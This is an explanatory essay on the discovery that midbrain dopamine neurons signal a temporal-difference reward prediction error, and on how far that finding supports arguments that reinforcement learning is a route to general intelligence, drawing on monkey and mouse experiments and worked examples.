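# The dopamine prediction-error finding as evidence in arguments about reward-driven AI

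## What did the dopamine recordings find, and what is a reward prediction error?

Dopamine is a chemical that some midbrain neurons release into other parts of the brain. In the 1990s researchers noticed that the firing of these neurons in monkeys resembles the error signal of temporal-difference (TD) learning, an AI algorithm that learns to predict reward. Some writers on AI have since taken this resemblance as evidence that learning from reward is a credible route to general intelligence, because brains appear to learn this way too. Others take it as evidence that reward shapes what a learner values without becoming the thing it values.

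### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In RL, reward is a number that scores an outcome, like the points for clearing a level of a video game. In an animal, reward is the brain's own evaluation of an outcome such as food, and it changes with the animal's state. For example, a glass of water is more rewarding after a long run than after a litre of lemonade. Value is the learner's estimate of the total reward to come from a given situation. A place near the front of a bakery queue has high value even before the person standing there has eaten anything.

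A policy is the rule, learned or given, that an agent uses to choose its actions, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is grey". Many RL systems keep the policy in one part, the actor, and the values in another, the critic. The system uses the critic's predictions to compute errors, which train both parts. The critic is roughly like a driving instructor who never touches the wheel but winces or nods at each turn. *Reinforcement learning in the brain* (Niv, 2009) describes a version in which the actor learns how its actions turned out only through the critic's error.

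Learners also differ in what they store. A model-free learner acts on stored values, like a commuter who takes the ring road because it has usually gone well. A model-based learner plans with a learned model of what leads to what, like a commuter who hears that a bridge has closed and works out a new route before getting stuck in traffic. Basic TD learning is model-free. Self-supervised learning uses no reward or outside label. The learner predicts parts of its own input and uses the actual input to correct its predictions, as when someone listening to a friend guesses the next word and then hears it.

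### The temporal-difference error

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner gets, or newly expects, and the reward it had predicted. *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a barista who gets a dollar tip from each of two regular customers. When both come in together, the barista predicts two dollars. If they tip only one dollar in total, the error is −1, and the barista expects less from each of them next time.

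The idea comes from the psychology of conditioning. Leon Kamin showed in the late 1960s that an animal which already expects food after a light learns next to nothing about a sound added to that light, and in 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built a learning rule on the principle that predictions change only when they turn out wrong. Their rule treats each trial as a single lump, so in the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who worked on artificial intelligence, developed a version that computes an error at every moment:

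δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Delta (δ) is the TD error. V(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the situation it is entering. The reward it receives on the way is r, which is zero most of the time. The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

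The formula rests on a consistency condition. If value means the total discounted reward to come, then V(now) must equal, on average, the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. When r + γV(next) and V(now) disagree, the first is the better informed of the two, since it includes one more step of actual experience. The learner therefore moves V(now) part of the way towards it:

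new V(now) = old V(now) + η × δ

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects at each go.

This makes it possible to learn before the final outcome is known. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), which compared the algorithm with the dopamine recordings, uses the example of a rat in a maze. A wrong turn may bring the rat to a dead end only many steps later, when it is hard to tell which turn was to blame. But once the rat has learned that a certain corridor has low value, entering it produces a negative error right after the turn responsible.

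### A light and a drop of juice

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments, and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let γ = 1, so that a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one, and let the learning rate be 0.5. Each trial then has two errors worth computing.

When the light comes on, the learner moves from having no cue to seeing the light, and no reward arrives, so the error is 0 + V(light) − 0. When the juice arrives, the trial is over and no more reward is expected, so the error is 1 + 0 − V(light). The value before the light stays at 0 throughout because this kind of model attaches values to cues, and there is no cue before the light.

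| Trial | V(light) at the start | Error at the light | Error at the juice | V(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

On the first trial, the light has no value yet and the juice is completely unexpected, so the juice produces an error of 1. Half of that error is added to the light's value, so on the second trial the light produces an error of 0.5 and the juice produces the remaining 0.5. After long training, the light produces the whole error and the juice produces none. In every row where the juice arrives, the two errors add up to 1, the full value of the juice. Because nothing predicts the light, training moves the error to an earlier moment without removing it.

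If the juice then fails to come, the error at the usual moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The size of the error depends on how large the prediction has grown. If the juice had gone missing on the fourth trial, the error would have been −0.875, and on the first trial it would have been zero.

### What Schultz recorded

Wolfram Schultz, a neurophysiologist then at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, originally wanted to find out what dopamine neurons contribute to motor control, because Parkinson's disease destroys them and impairs movement (Gadye, 2021, *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error*). He used fine electrodes to record from single neurons while awake monkeys performed simple tasks. His autobiographical chapter, *Wolfram Schultz* (Society for Neuroscience, 2022), shows that the interpretation of the recordings developed slowly.

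Early tasks with many stimuli and large arm movements produced only modest changes in the firing of dopamine neurons. Schultz then simplified the task by building a small food box whose door sprang open so that the monkey could reach in and take a raisin or a bit of apple. Less than 100 milliseconds after the door opened, the neurons fired a burst of a few extra impulses that lasted less than 200 milliseconds. More than half of the dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, a midbrain region, responded this way, as did more than 90 percent of those in the neighbouring ventral tegmental area. At that stage, the burst could have reflected general alertness, the sound of the door, the start of the reach, or the prospect of food.

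The next experiments ruled out these candidates one at a time. Schultz and Ranulfo Romo covered the box so that the monkey could not see inside, let it reach in whenever it liked, and fixed the food to a wire that registered the touch. The neurons fired when the monkey touched the food. On occasional trials with no food on the wire, the neurons either did not burst or fired below their usual rate, although the monkey had made the same movement and touched the same wire. So the response had to do with the food. But when the opening door prompted the reach, the neurons responded to the door opening and not to the food.

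Tomas Ljungberg, who joined the laboratory in 1987, proposed a proper conditioning experiment. A small light replaced the door, a lever replaced the reach into the box, and measured drops of apple juice replaced the food. At first the neurons fired at the juice. During training they stopped responding to the juice and began responding to the light, at about the time the monkey began to reach for the lever. In a simpler test, Schultz and Jacques Mirenowicz gave a monkey unexpected drops of juice, with no task or cue, and the neurons responded strongly.

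Schultz and Ljungberg discovered the dip by accident one morning in the summer of 1989. They were telling each other jokes during a long recording session and failed to notice that the monkey was making mistakes, for which it got no juice. When they looked, the neurons had stopped firing for a couple of hundred milliseconds at the moment when the juice would have come. They then withheld the juice on purpose after correct performance and saw the same pause. This was strange because, as Schultz writes in the Society for Neuroscience chapter, "Neurons do not respond to absent events". He settled on the explanation that the neurons were responding to a failed prediction, since the light had predicted juice that did not come.

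Schultz found the pattern before he had a theory to explain it. In 1993, on a short sabbatical in Cambridge, he asked the psychologist Anthony Dickinson what function might depend on a reward being unpredictable, and Dickinson opened a textbook at the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The word "error" worried Schultz at first, since a monkey that receives juice has made no mistake. He came to use it more broadly, for a difference between what was predicted and what happened. He compares it to finding that the pub has run out of one's favourite ale, when the drinker has done nothing wrong but the evening is worse than predicted.

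### The match with the algorithm

Theorists made the step from Rescorla–Wagner to TD learning. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski published the comparison between TD learning and dopamine recordings in 1996. Montague counted seven rejections before publication, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. The better-known paper by Schultz and colleagues followed in *Science* on 14 March 1997. It is a review, and its contribution was to compare existing recordings with a simulation.

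The argument rests on three recordings from the same neuron, each of which matches a row in the table above. In the first, the monkey gets juice that nothing has predicted, and the neuron fires a burst. This matches trial 1, where the error at the juice is 1. In the second, the trained monkey sees the light and then gets its juice. The neuron fires a burst at the light, and its firing does not change at the juice. This matches the state after long training, where the error is 1 at the light and 0 at the juice. In the third, the light comes on, but the monkey responds wrongly and gets no juice. The neuron's firing drops below its resting rate when the juice was due, which matches the error of −1.

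Dopamine neurons fire at a low, steady rate even when nothing happens, so the proposal is that their firing rate equals this baseline plus δ. A burst represents a positive error and a pause a negative one. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that pauses can vary less in depth than bursts can in height, because firing cannot fall below zero. Niv ran a similar simulation with γ = 1 and compared it with Schultz's recordings. She attributes some of the remaining differences in size and spread to this asymmetry, and others to the delay before the juice not being perfectly fixed in the real task.

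The pause came more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus in between. The monkey's brain must therefore have kept track of when the juice was due, which the worked example leaves out by treating the wait as a single step. In the full model, the light sets off a series of internal signals, one for each time step after its onset, each with its own adjustable weight. Learning then works backwards along the series from the juice to the light. Schultz and colleagues simulated this with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. The error began at step 60 and ended up at step 10, and leaving out the reward partway through training produced a sharp negative error at step 60. They acknowledged that this series of signals was an assumption, and that almost nothing was known about how a brain represents a stimulus over such stretches of time.

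Bursts to surprising juice, no burst to predicted juice and a pause at missing juice would all more or less fit the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which is older and simpler than TD learning. The evidence for TD learning in particular came from a task with two signals, in which one light showed the monkey which lever to press and a later one was the signal to go. The burst moved first from the juice to the "go" signal, and then to the earlier instruction. TD learning gives the same result if a tone is added before the light in the worked example. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0.5, which raises the value of the tone to 0.25. After long training the tone has a value of 1, and the error is 1 at the tone, 1 − 1 = 0 at the light, and 0 at the juice. The error moves to the earlier cue because the term γV(next) makes a change in what the learner expects count as much as a change in what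 it gets, whereas in the Rescorla–Wagner rule only the reward itself can produce an error.

The paper also proposed that the same δ that corrects predictions could train actions, if the brain repeats whatever it was doing when dopamine rose and avoids whatever it was doing when dopamine fell. The dopamine neurons would then carry the error that passes from critic to actor. The evidence for this in 1997 was mostly indirect. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors were slower to learn to press a bar for food, and rats would press bars to stimulate the relevant pathways electrically, often in preference to food or sex. The recordings themselves show a correlation between firing and surprise in a few simple tasks, and later experiments have tested both the fit and the causal claim more rigorously.

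Schultz and colleagues note that behavioural data on how animals learn to predict had inspired the TD algorithm. Because it was modelled partly on conditioned animals, the algorithm was more likely than an arbitrary one to resemble something inside them. The match at the level of single neurons was still a surprise, since Sutton and Barto did not have the dopamine recordings.

### Neither the reward nor pleasure

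In trained monkeys, the dopamine neurons' response to juice faded. This contradicted the dominant view when Schultz began, which was that dopamine was the brain's reward signal. On that view the neurons should have fired at every drop, since every drop was as good as the last. Niv stresses that the response faded just as the monkeys began to lick and reach in anticipation of the juice, so they had not lost interest in it. The formula also distinguishes reward from prediction error. The reward, r, is one of three terms used to calculate the prediction error, δ, which can be zero when r is large (juice that the monkey fully expects) or positive when r is zero (a light that signals juice is coming).

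The signal also differs from value, although people sometimes describe it as value. In the simulation, value rises when the cue appears and stays high until the reward arrives, while the error is a brief spike at the cue. The dopamine signal is therefore closer to a correction than to an estimate. It doesn't identify the reward, since juice and apple set off the same burst. Schultz and colleagues noted that an agent with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They concluded that other brain structures must work out what the reward is, while dopamine signals only how much better or worse things have gone than predicted.

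The recordings don't measure pleasure. Schultz counts happiness among the functions of reward but calls it untestable in animals. If the burst were enjoyment, a trained monkey would enjoy the lamp and get nothing from the juice, and the data give no reason to believe that. The signal may still have some connection with feeling. The psychiatrist Ray Dolan, who has studied similar signals in people, told Gadye that the dopamine released by a pleasant surprise also affects how happy a person feels. If he is right, the error signal affects mood as well as learning.

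## How was the finding used to argue for reinforcement learning as a route to general intelligence, and does the argument hold?

The clearest version of the argument comes from DeepMind, a London AI company whose co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has a doctorate in neuroscience. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that there are a vast number of ways to design a machine that might be intelligent, and that probably very few of them work. They suggest looking to the human brain for clues because it is the only proof that general intelligence is possible.

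Hassabis and colleagues say that neuroscience can suggest new algorithms to AI researchers and validate existing ones. If a known algorithm turns up in the brain, that is "strong support for its plausibility as an integral component" of a general intelligence. They say such a finding should also affect where a research programme spends its effort. They conclude that if an algorithm performs worse than hoped but turns out to be central to how the brain works, a harder push to make it work in machines will probably be worthwhile.

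This passage doesn't mention dopamine, which comes up eight pages later, in a part about what AI has done for neuroscience. There, Hassabis and colleagues write that the recordings provide evidence that the brain implements a form of TD learning.

Hassabis connects the two points in DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. He says that RL came from engineering, and that in the 1990s researchers discovered that the brain does a form of it too. He reasons that since the brain is a general intelligence, RL could plausibly be one component of an AI system. He calls this use of neuroscience "validation", so the inference can be called the validation argument. He also makes a stronger claim than the paper, in which extra effort on an algorithm that isn't working yet was only "likely to pay off". In the interview, he says it is worth pushing harder on such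 an algorithm because "eventually this must work because the proof of concept is the brain".

*AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a blog post about the paper, says more cautiously that if an artificial algorithm mimics a function of the brain, the approach "may be on the right track". *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) uses almost the same words about a newer kind of RL that seemed to match dopamine recordings from mice.

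### History, plausibility and investment

Some people cite the dopamine finding without making the validation argument. ACM (2025), the Association for Computing Machinery, mentioned dopamine as history when it announced the Turing Award for Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton. It wrote that neuroscience had partly inspired RL, and that RL "has returned the favor" by providing the best explanations for many findings about the dopamine system. This describes AI's contribution to neuroscience. As evidence of RL's contribution to AI, ACM cites engineering results, such as a program that beat the best human Go players, a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, and the use of human feedback to train ChatGPT.

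In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas tells the same history but describes the fit between TD learning and dopamine as approximate. He warns against taking the recordings as proof that the brain implements TD learning as Sutton formulated it.

DeepMind's researchers use the history to argue both that reinforcement learning is a plausible part of general intelligence and that it is worth investing in. These claims are different, because a very plausible part of general intelligence can still be a poor investment if it already works well enough or if another missing part is holding up progress. A method that will probably fail can also be a good investment if trying it is cheap and success would be very useful.

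### The argument in premises

The version in the 2017 paper has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
2. The brain learns partly by TD learning, which is a form of RL.
3. If a generally intelligent system uses an algorithm, that algorithm is a plausible part of other generally intelligent systems.
4. So RL is a plausible part of a generally intelligent AI.

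It takes another premise to conclude that RL is a route to general intelligence:

5. RL provides much of what makes the brain generally intelligent.
6. So a developer who keeps improving RL is on a credible route to general intelligence.

No one in this debate disputes premise 1. Most of these writers accept premise 2, an empirical claim, in some form, but *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an essay concerned with controlling advanced AI, suggests that no part of the brain does TD learning.

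Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. The brain also controls breathing and body temperature, presumably by some procedure, but few people would expect a general intelligence to need such a procedure. Hassabis and colleagues narrow the comparison a little by focusing on what the brain computes and by what method, not on how its cells carry the method out. But that doesn't exclude the control of breathing or temperature. To be useful, premise 3 needs the added claim that the algorithm contributes to the brain's intelligence, which is already a step towards premise 5.

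The recordings provide very little support for premise 5. They show how some midbrain neurons respond when a monkey gets more or less juice than it expected, but not how much of the monkey's intelligence, let alone a person's, depends on that response.

### A part is not the whole

The dopamine finding is evidence that an intelligent system can include learning from reward prediction errors. It doesn't follow that this kind of learning is what makes the system intelligent, or that the way to improve a less capable AI system is to keep adding more reinforcement learning.

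Hassabis and colleagues claim only that an algorithm found in the brain is a plausible component of general intelligence, and they deny that the brain learns by "a single, global optimization principle". They describe the brain as a set of interacting subsystems for functions such as memory, language and cognitive control. For example, reward-based learning gradually builds up the values of situations and actions, while a separate kind of memory that depends on the hippocampus can store an event after a single experience.

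Hassabis and colleagues also describe two weaknesses of model-free RL. It needs a lot of experience to learn accurate values, and it doesn't adapt when the value of an outcome changes. They attribute people's greater flexibility to model-based planning.

Agüera y Arcas argues that the brain must be doing something more than TD learning, contrary to the simple reading of the dopamine recordings. He points out that researchers applied TD learning to backgammon with great success in the 1990s, but that it failed, at least at first, on more complex games that people play without trouble.

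This seems to conflict with the 2017 paper, which credits TD methods and related techniques with expert play in Go. But the Go program also searched ahead through possible moves, and Hassabis and colleagues say this search played a key role. The success in Go is therefore evidence for RL as a component, but not evidence that TD learning alone would have been enough.

A more interesting reply from defenders of RL is that a simple learner can train a better one. In some AI experiments, researchers used RL to adjust the connections of a neural network with a short-term memory. The network then began to learn new tasks through its own internal activity, faster than the original algorithm could. Hassabis and colleagues suggest that slow, dopamine-driven learning may similarly produce a separate, faster learner in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. If they are right, TD learning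 could still be important even though people learn faster than it allows, because it might be responsible for the faster learner. The reply shows how premise 5 could be true, but the evidence for it has to come from the prefrontal cortex, since the dopamine recordings would look the same if the faster learner had some other origin.

### Mice have the signal too

Harvard MCB's *Uchida Lab Connects Machine Learning Theory to Biological Brains* reports evidence that rodents use temporal-difference (TD) learning. If mice, monkeys and people all have the same dopamine prediction-error signal, that signal can't explain why only people do mathematics.

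The objection works against the claim that dopamine explains what is special about human intelligence. It doesn't show that RL is unnecessary, because a general intelligence may still need a mechanism that people share with other animals. People also share planning with other animals, and nobody concludes that a general intelligence could do without it. Hassabis and colleagues point out that scrub jays take future conditions into account when they hide food, and that rats use something like a map to find their way around.

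Sutton's bolder reply is that people differ little from other animals. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, and that these are the abilities AI developers want to reproduce. He gave the example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, each generation must begin by imitating its elders. Sutton accepted the example but still called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction.

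If Sutton is right that most of human intelligence is already present in mice, finding the signal in mice strengthens the case for RL. In Patel's view, the signal belongs to the part of intelligence that is easier to explain. Dopamine recordings can't settle this, because both views predict the same neural responses to juice. Sutton's evidence is mostly about how animals and infants behave, so his argument depends little on the recordings.

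Read Montague, one of the theorists who first compared TD learning with the recordings, has suggested another reason to take the signal's presence in other animals as support for RL. He told Virginia Tech that the ability to learn values has probably evolved repeatedly, as did eyes, which may have evolved separately 40 to 50 times. If unrelated animals had each evolved TD learning, that would suggest it is an especially good solution to a common problem.

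Montague's argument needs examples from animals that evolved the method separately. Agüera y Arcas says that evolution has conserved dopamine signalling for hundreds of millions of years. Mice and monkeys therefore probably have similar dopamine systems because they inherited them from a common ancestor. If so, the two species count as only one example.

### One discovery or two?

Neuroscientists' discovery of TD learning in the brain would be more impressive if engineers had first invented it without any help from biology. Two independent searches would then have reached the same answer, which is a better sign than a match in which one drew on the other, just as two students' matching answers are more convincing if neither copied.

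In the podcast interview, Hassabis makes the discoveries sound independent, saying that RL came first from engineering and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things efficiently. But in the paper, he and his colleagues describe the development of TD learning as "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioned animals. They single out second-order conditioning, in which an animal that has learned that a bell predicts food comes to respond to a light that has only ever predicted the bell. TD learning explains this because it passes value back from one cue to an earlier one.

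Sutton's account is closer to the paper. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he told Stephen Hanson that his work on RL originated in animal learning theory. He also described a "tiny corner" of engineering, operations research, in which people computed the best policy for maximising reward without any learning. ACM similarly says that observations from psychology motivated Barto and Sutton, who then drew on existing mathematics for making decisions under uncertainty. Much of the mathematics therefore came from engineering, while the idea of an animal that has to find out for itself what brings reward came from psychology.

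The match is therefore somewhere between a single discovery and two independent ones. Sutton and Barto worked partly from animal behaviour, which made a match more likely, but they did so without the dopamine recordings, and many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The recordings support their reconstruction of how animals learn, but they aren't independent evidence that this is a good way to learn.

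A defender can reply that computer experiments provided independent evidence. Programs that played backgammon, Atari games and Go tested whether TD learning and related methods are useful, and those tests didn't depend on the dopamine recordings from monkeys. This is a fair reply, and it strengthens the case for RL, but the added support comes from engineering rather than from the match between dopamine and TD learning.

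### How far should the match change someone's mind?

How strongly the finding supports the argument depends on how likely it would have been anyway, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that RL is central to intelligence and a 50% chance that it serves only habits and appetites, such as learning when food is on its way. Suppose also that the chance of finding the dopamine match is 90% if RL is central and 70% if it serves only habits and appetites.

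Now imagine 200 worlds, 100 of each kind. Researchers find the match in 90 of the worlds where RL is central and in 70 of the others, which makes 160 worlds with a match. RL is central in 90 of those 160. Someone who learns about the match should therefore raise their belief from 50% to 90/160, or about 56%. In the usual notation:

P(central given match) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

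The belief moves so little because the match was likely either way. A thirsty monkey has good reason to learn when juice is coming, whether or not the same kind of learning also lies behind its cleverest behaviour. Other invented numbers give other results:

| Assumption | Chance of a match if RL is central | Chance of a match if RL serves only habits and appetites | Belief before | Belief after |
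|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 70% | 50% | 56% |
| The person starts out sceptical | 90% | 70% | 20% | 24% |
| Modelling the algorithm on animals made a match likely anyway | 95% | 85% | 50% | 53% |
| Habits and appetites rarely need TD learning | 90% | 30% | 50% | 75% |

To treat the match as strong evidence, an enthusiast for RL would have to show, as in the last row, that a brain that used reward only for habits and appetites would probably not have used TD learning. But the experiments that produced the match studied appetite, by giving juice to thirsty monkeys, so the 30% figure is hard to defend.

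Evidence that was likely either way can still matter a lot if it fails to appear. In the original example, the chance of finding no match was 10% if RL was central and 30% if it wasn't. Finding no match would therefore have lowered the belief that RL was central from 50% to 10/40, or 25%, a larger change than the increase from finding a match.

The 90% is also open to question, because a method can be very useful in AI without an obvious counterpart in the brain. One example is backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting the connections in a neural network with many layers. Engineers used it even though, according to Hassabis and colleagues, researchers long considered several of its features biologically implausible. They also report more recent work suggesting that brains could do something similar. If important algorithms can lack a match in the brain, the chance of a match should be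 below 90% even if RL is central. If that chance were 75%, compared with 70% if RL is not central, the belief would rise only to about 52%.

The example also leaves out the 2017 paper's position, which is that RL is one important component among several. Suppose someone divides their belief equally among the views that RL is central, that it is one component among several, and that it serves only habits and appetites. If the match is 90% likely on each of the first two views, belief in each rises from 33% to 36%. The match is slight evidence against the third view, but it doesn't favor either of the first two over the other.

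### Is it a reason to invest?

Even a small change in belief can be worth acting on. Hassabis compares research to scrabbling around in the dark, where any signpost is valuable. A laboratory choosing between two unproven methods that look equally good has a reason to first try the one with a counterpart in the brain. This guidance was especially useful when there was little other evidence to guide the choice. Hassabis recalls that almost nobody was investing in AI around 2010, when he was looking for money to start DeepMind.

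His stronger claim, that RL must eventually work because the brain is the proof of concept, doesn't follow. The brain proves that RL can work as part of a system that also has memory, planning, and whatever evolution has built in before birth. RL alone may perform badly because those other parts are missing, and then more work on RL won't fix the problem. Even a method that is sound in principle could still need far more experience than a laboratory can provide. Hassabis and colleagues leave room for this by describing biological plausibility as a guide, not a strict requirement, and saying that what matters in engineering is what works.

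By the time of the Turing Award, developers had much more direct evidence from RL's performance in machines. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google, which funds the prize, says in ACM's announcement that the tools Barto and Sutton developed have driven billions of dollars in investment. Investors who can see how well RL performs in machines learn much less from how a monkey's dopamine neurons respond to juice.

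Animals are still a useful guide to what machines can't yet do. Patel remarks that mammals keep learning throughout their lives, while AI systems don't, and Sutton thinks that systems that learn from their own experience will eventually overtake today's language models. Squirrels show that lifelong learning is possible with a fairly small brain. That is a good reason to aim for the ability in AI, but how much of a squirrel's learning comes from reward is still an open question.

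## Do dopamine neurons really signal a temporal-difference error?

Both arguments from the dopamine finding assume that the brain learns partly by TD learning. The monkey recordings support this, although *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that only 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons in those experiments showed the pattern. The recordings also do not show whether the firing causes learning or only accompanies it.

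### Switching the signal on

In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested the causal claim with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on through an optical fibre. They used Kamin's blocking effect. Rats first learned that they could get sugar water from a port while a sound was playing. Then a light came on together with the sound, and the rats got the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the sugar. In this experiment, though, the researchers activated dopamine neurons for one second whenever the sugar arrived, to imitate the burst that a surprising reward would cause.

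If the dopamine burst drives learning, these rats should have learned about the light, and they did. On the first trial with the light alone, they spent more time at the port than either of two control groups. One control group got the same laser light but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to it. The other got its dopamine bursts between trials, so extra dopamine at the wrong time wasn't enough. The effect was brief, and over all three test trials the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

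The stimulation might have made the sugar more rewarding, and so better than the rats expected. Steinberg and colleagues checked this by stimulating the neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavours, and the rats didn't come to prefer that flavour. In another experiment they replaced the sugar with plain water, which normally makes rats lose interest in the sound. Rats that got dopamine bursts with the water kept going to the port. A day later, without stimulation, they still got there faster than the controls but no longer spent more time there.

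These experiments show that a well-timed burst can cause learning, but not that it causes TD learning, since the older Rescorla–Wagner rule explains blocking equally well. It is also unclear what the rats learned. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which, with and without reward. In model-free TD learning, a positive error should add value to whatever cue came before it. In all three experiments, the cues gained no value, but the rats learned to associate them with the events that followed. That looks more like building a model of the world than storing values.

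### A circuit that subtracts

To compute a TD error, a brain has to compare the value of each moment with the value of the moment before. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) propose a circuit that does this. It connects the dopamine neurons with D1 neurons, cells in the striatum that have one type of dopamine receptor. The striatum is a region deep in the brain that receives much of the brain's dopamine.

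A natural reward such as water sets off learning all over the brain, so the researchers used direct stimulation of dopamine fibres instead. Mice smelled one of two odours. After one odour, the researchers stimulated dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, on 75 percent of trials; the other was never followed by stimulation. Over many days, dopamine release in five mice began to rise at the odour paired with stimulation, respond less to expected stimulation, and dip when the stimulation failed to come. The rise and the dip were real but small, at about 5 percent of the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons responded increasingly to the paired odour but not to the dopamine itself, as expected of a value signal.

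The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, using seven patterns, and recorded the dopamine neurons' response. If value jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back to 0 with no reward, TD learning with γ at 0.9 predicts an error of 0.9 at the jump, 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at each step while the value stays high, and −1 at the drop. The dopamine response had the same shape, with a burst when the stimulation began, a level below baseline while it continued, and a sharp dip when it ended. If γ were 1, the response would be at baseline while the stimulation continued, and a model with γ fixed at 1 fitted the data worse. A model with a single subtraction of this kind accounted for 81 percent of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it, and more complicated models did no better.

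Campbell and colleagues also tested mice that had learned to expect real water after an odour. When they silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens with a drug, the dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and much more to the expected water, while their response to unexpected water didn't change. This is what should happen if the drug removes part of the prediction.

*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), a news report for The Transmitter, gives other neuroscientists' views on the preprint. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton thinks it strengthens the standard theory, but says it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value, where the error signals go, and how different areas use them. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham isn't sure how far the results apply to mice behaving naturally. The mice changed their facial movements after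 the odour training, and Costa would like to see whether the stimulation also changes their choices. He adds that other brain regions may have contributed, because the mice were awake.

The experiment on untrained mice is the best evidence so far that part of the brain is built to compute something like a TD error. But the researchers supplied the input themselves. For the circuit to carry out TD learning, the D1 neurons must also carry values learned from the dopamine errors. The odour experiment suggests that they do, but its effects were small, and the values came from artificial bursts.

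### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) challenge the TD account most directly in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In TD learning, an animal learns how much reward to expect after a cue. Jeong and colleagues suggest that animals instead look back from a reward and work out which cues came before it more often than chance would explain. Suppose a dog gets a meal after every bell, but also gets just as many meals without a bell. Looking forward from a bell, the dog can always expect a meal, but when it looks back from its meals, it finds that only half of them followed a bell.

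Jeong and colleagues call their model ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). It proposes that dopamine marks an event whose causes are worth learning, such as food, or a cue that the animal has learned leads to food. ANCCR can reproduce most of the classic results, including blocking, so they designed eleven tests for which ANCCR and TD learning predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core of mice because the evidence for prediction errors is strongest there.

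In the simplest test, untrained mice got drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals reward prediction errors, the dopamine response to each drop should be largest at first and then shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Under ANCCR, the response should grow, because it depends on how often sugar has come in the past, and at first the mouse has no such history. The response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need to learn that sugar was good.

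In another test, Jeong and colleagues lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 seconds to 9. If γ is 0.9 per second, the tone's value should fall from 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 of the sugar's value to 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. Campbell and colleagues' estimate of γ, 0.53 per second, would imply a much larger proportional fall, from about 0.15 to 0.003. The mice learned the new delay, but their dopamine response to the tone didn't change significantly.

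Three of the other tests gave these results, which Jeong and colleagues say fit ANCCR:

| Test | What TD learning predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second cue sounds while the mouse is waiting for the reward from the first | Dopamine dips at the second cue, because the reward now seems further away | Dopamine rose, but less than at the first cue |
| One cue predicts another cue, which predicts sugar | The response grows at the later cue first, then at the earlier one | Both responses grew together and separated later |
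| The same sequence, with dopamine neurons suppressed from the later cue until the sugar | The mice don't learn the task | Every mouse learned it |

The test with two cues matters most for the premise because the gradual movement of the burst to earlier cues was the main reason to prefer TD learning to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and it didn't appear in this test. Jeong and colleagues also found no gradual shift of the burst from the reward back to the cue within a trial, although Uchida's laboratory had reported one. Researchers at Harvard University suggest that earlier studies missed this shift because well-trained animals tend to treat any new odour as a possible sign of reward, which complicates their dopamine responses. That may not explain the result in Jeong and colleagues' mice, which were learning about a sound.

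### How TD's defenders have replied

The predictions of TD learning depend on which situations, or states, the animal distinguishes. A mouse that treats the wait between trials as a state with its own value will have different errors from one that ignores the wait. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out TD learning for every possible set of states. They claim to have refuted it only under the usual assumptions about those states.

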